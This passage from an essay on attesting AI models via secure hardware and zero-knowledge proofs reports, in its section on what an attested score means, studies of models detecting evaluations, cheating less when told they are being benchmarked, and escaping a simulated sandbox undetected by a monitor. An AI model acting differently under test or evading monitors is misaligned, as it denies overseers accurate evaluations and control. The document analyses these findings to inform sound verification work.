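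The auditor then needs another 4,600 for the next version of the model, because the company has seen the first set. This is a disadvantage of zero-knowledge proofs, in which the company runs the model itself and so has to read the questions. In the Attestable Audits protocol, the test stays encrypted until it is inside the TEE, so the auditor can use it again, although each published score reveals a little about it. Fresh data does not protect against a change in the population, so a model that passed on last year's claims may do badly after a flood.

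### Whether the attested model gives the answers

An insurer that passes the audit could switch to another model the next day. Luck and colleagues describe a second stage to prevent this. The auditor approves the commitment to the audited model, and the insurer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model made each decision. The customer learns nothing about the model except that it is the one the auditor approved.

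It is practical to prove every answer from a decision tree, but doing so for a large language model still takes too long. PAL\*M and Attestable Audits use attestation quotes for the same purpose, with one for each answer or chat.

A company could also save work by proving only some answers. The company would publish a commitment with each answer, and an auditor would later pick answers at random and demand proofs. If the company had used an unapproved model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it. The method works only if the company can't predict which answers the auditor will pick. Even then, the auditor finds the substitution only after it has harmed some customers.

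Even a proof for every answer leaves gaps. A quote can establish that model e7 received application 0d and returned "Approve", but the bank may have typed in the wrong income, or a manager may have overruled the model and refused the loan. Most applicants will get a letter without a quote, so unless somebody checks quotes on their behalf, the bank can use an unattested model for anyone it expects not to ask. An applicant could check more if the letter included the quote and a copy of the application as the model received it.

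### What an attested score means

Even if the hardware, data and model are all genuine and the test is fresh, the quote proves only that a certain model got a certain score on a certain test. A buyer wants to know how the model will behave in use. That may differ from its behavior on the test, particularly with recent language models, because many of them detect when they are being tested.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

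A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models do behave differently. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), investigators looked at the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

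There is a tentative answer for one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

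If Anthropic had attested both results with PAL\*M, there would be two valid quotes for the same model, one giving 34% and the other 7%. Apart from the scores and the challenges, they would differ only in the hash of the test. A buyer who saw only the second would have no reason to suspect anything. Neither figure is necessarily the rate in ordinary use, since the first also came from an artificial task.

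An evaluation can also understate how safely a model behaves in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its score substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The models that did much worse in evaluations were also the ones that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. So a verifier can't correct an attested score by assuming that models always behave better when tested.

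OpenAI has started to directly track the difference between evaluations and real use, and attestation could help. An enclave could run a published scoring program on a random sample of real conversations and sign only the overall rate. The model would have no test to notice, and outsiders would not read the conversations. The rate would cover only past use, and the sample might miss a rare but disastrous failure.

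The same caution applies to attesting a safeguard. A company could use secure hardware to prove that a monitoring program checks everything its AI agents do. In another of AISI's experiments, researchers told models to try to get out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped from the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of their attempts. An attestation that the monitor was running would have been true in every run, including those in which the model escaped undetected. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

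AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. That is a sensible way to find out what the model can do, but customers use a different system. If the attestations covered the safeguards as well as the weights, a verifier could tell from the measurements that the two systems differ, but not how much the difference matters.

### Three sets of assumptions

Chantasantitam and colleagues argue that only secure hardware is efficient, scalable, versatile and secure enough for attesting models, and that zero-knowledge proofs and inference from the weights fall short. They are right about efficiency, but which method is most secure depends on who holds the machine, because a zero-knowledge proof, unlike secure hardware, is equally convincing whether the machine is in a bank's basement or Google's data centre.

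| What the verifier assumes | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | Classifier that reads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can forge the evidence | The chips are sound, and nobody has tampered with them or stolen a key | Certain mathematical problems are hard, and for some proofs nobody kept the secret numbers used in the set-up | The prover can't adjust the weights to fool the classifier |
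| The evidence concerns the right property | Someone competent has examined the measured program | Someone competent has examined the proven statement and the proof software | The verifier's own data and models resemble the prover's |
| The training data is genuine | A certifier or signed records | A certifier or signed records | A certifier, since invented records affect the weights like real ones |
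| The attested model is the one in use | A quote for each answer or chat | A proof for each answer | Some separate check, because the verdict covers only the weights submitted |
| The model behaves in use as it did in the test | Separate evidence | Separate evidence | Not applicable, as there is no test of behaviour |

Duddu and colleagues' own tests cast doubt on the assumption that the classifier resists forgery, and TEE.fail cast doubt on the same assumption for hardware that its owner can physically access. For a bank that runs its own servers, a zero-knowledge proof is the safest choice wherever one is practical, such as for proving the share of women in a signed dataset. For training a large model, only hardware attestation is practical, and the lender should ask who controls the building that houses the hardware.

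### Why attest at all

Because the verifier must still trust so much, it is fair to ask whether attestation is worth the trouble. Luck and colleagues warn of a false sense of security. A buyer who takes "attested" to mean "safe" would be better off having no attestation quote and being more suspicious.

The usual alternative, however, is an unattested model card, and a developer caught publishing a false number in one can call it a mistake. Forging a quote requires buying equipment, opening a server and extracting a key, which is very hard to explain as an accident. The $1,000 price understates the deterrent for a company with a reputation to protect, which is mainly that several employees would know about the forgery.

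Attestation also preserves evidence. If a court obtains the bank's loan records in five years, it can hash them and compare the result with 3a. A bank that trained on other data would then have to explain why its signed statement doesn't match its records.

The argument is strongest between parties that can't inspect each other. Two AI companies might agree that neither will release a model that scores above some limit on a test of dangerous abilities. Neither will give its model to the other, and neither has much reason to trust the other's claims about its score. With a protocol like Attestable Audits, each could encrypt its own test for a TEE in a third company's data centre and learn only the other's score. They would still have to settle whether the tests are good and whether each company submitted the model it intends to release. Attestation quotes from the released model would help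 settle the second question.

Under an agreement between countries, a government that checks quotes from a foreign laboratory has to trust the chip manufacturer, which may be subject to the laboratory's own government. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* raises the suspicion that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the processors they sell, and that a government could order them to hand over the keys in secret. The post describes this as speculation, but a rival state would have to take it seriously.

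One response is to repeat the calculation on machines in several countries, since a single honest operator is enough to expose a false result. Suppose each of three operators has an independent one-in-ten chance of being corrupt. The chance that all three are corrupt, and so could agree on a false answer, is one in a thousand. But each operator also holds the confidential data, and the chance that at least one is corrupt and could leak it is 27%. Repetition therefore suits a calculation on public data much better than one on a secret model. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this trade-off between detecting false results and protecting secrets, because the verifying country could check the proof on its own computers without receiving the model, but nobody can yet produce one for the training of a leading model.

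A quote can show that one training run kept to the rules, but it can't show that no other run took place, for example on machines that don't attest. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to enforce limits on large training runs that takes this into account. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep records that let inspectors confirm which training run had produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock. Attestation could take over some of the inspectors' work on declared chips, but finding undeclared ones would still require customs records, site visits and intelligence.
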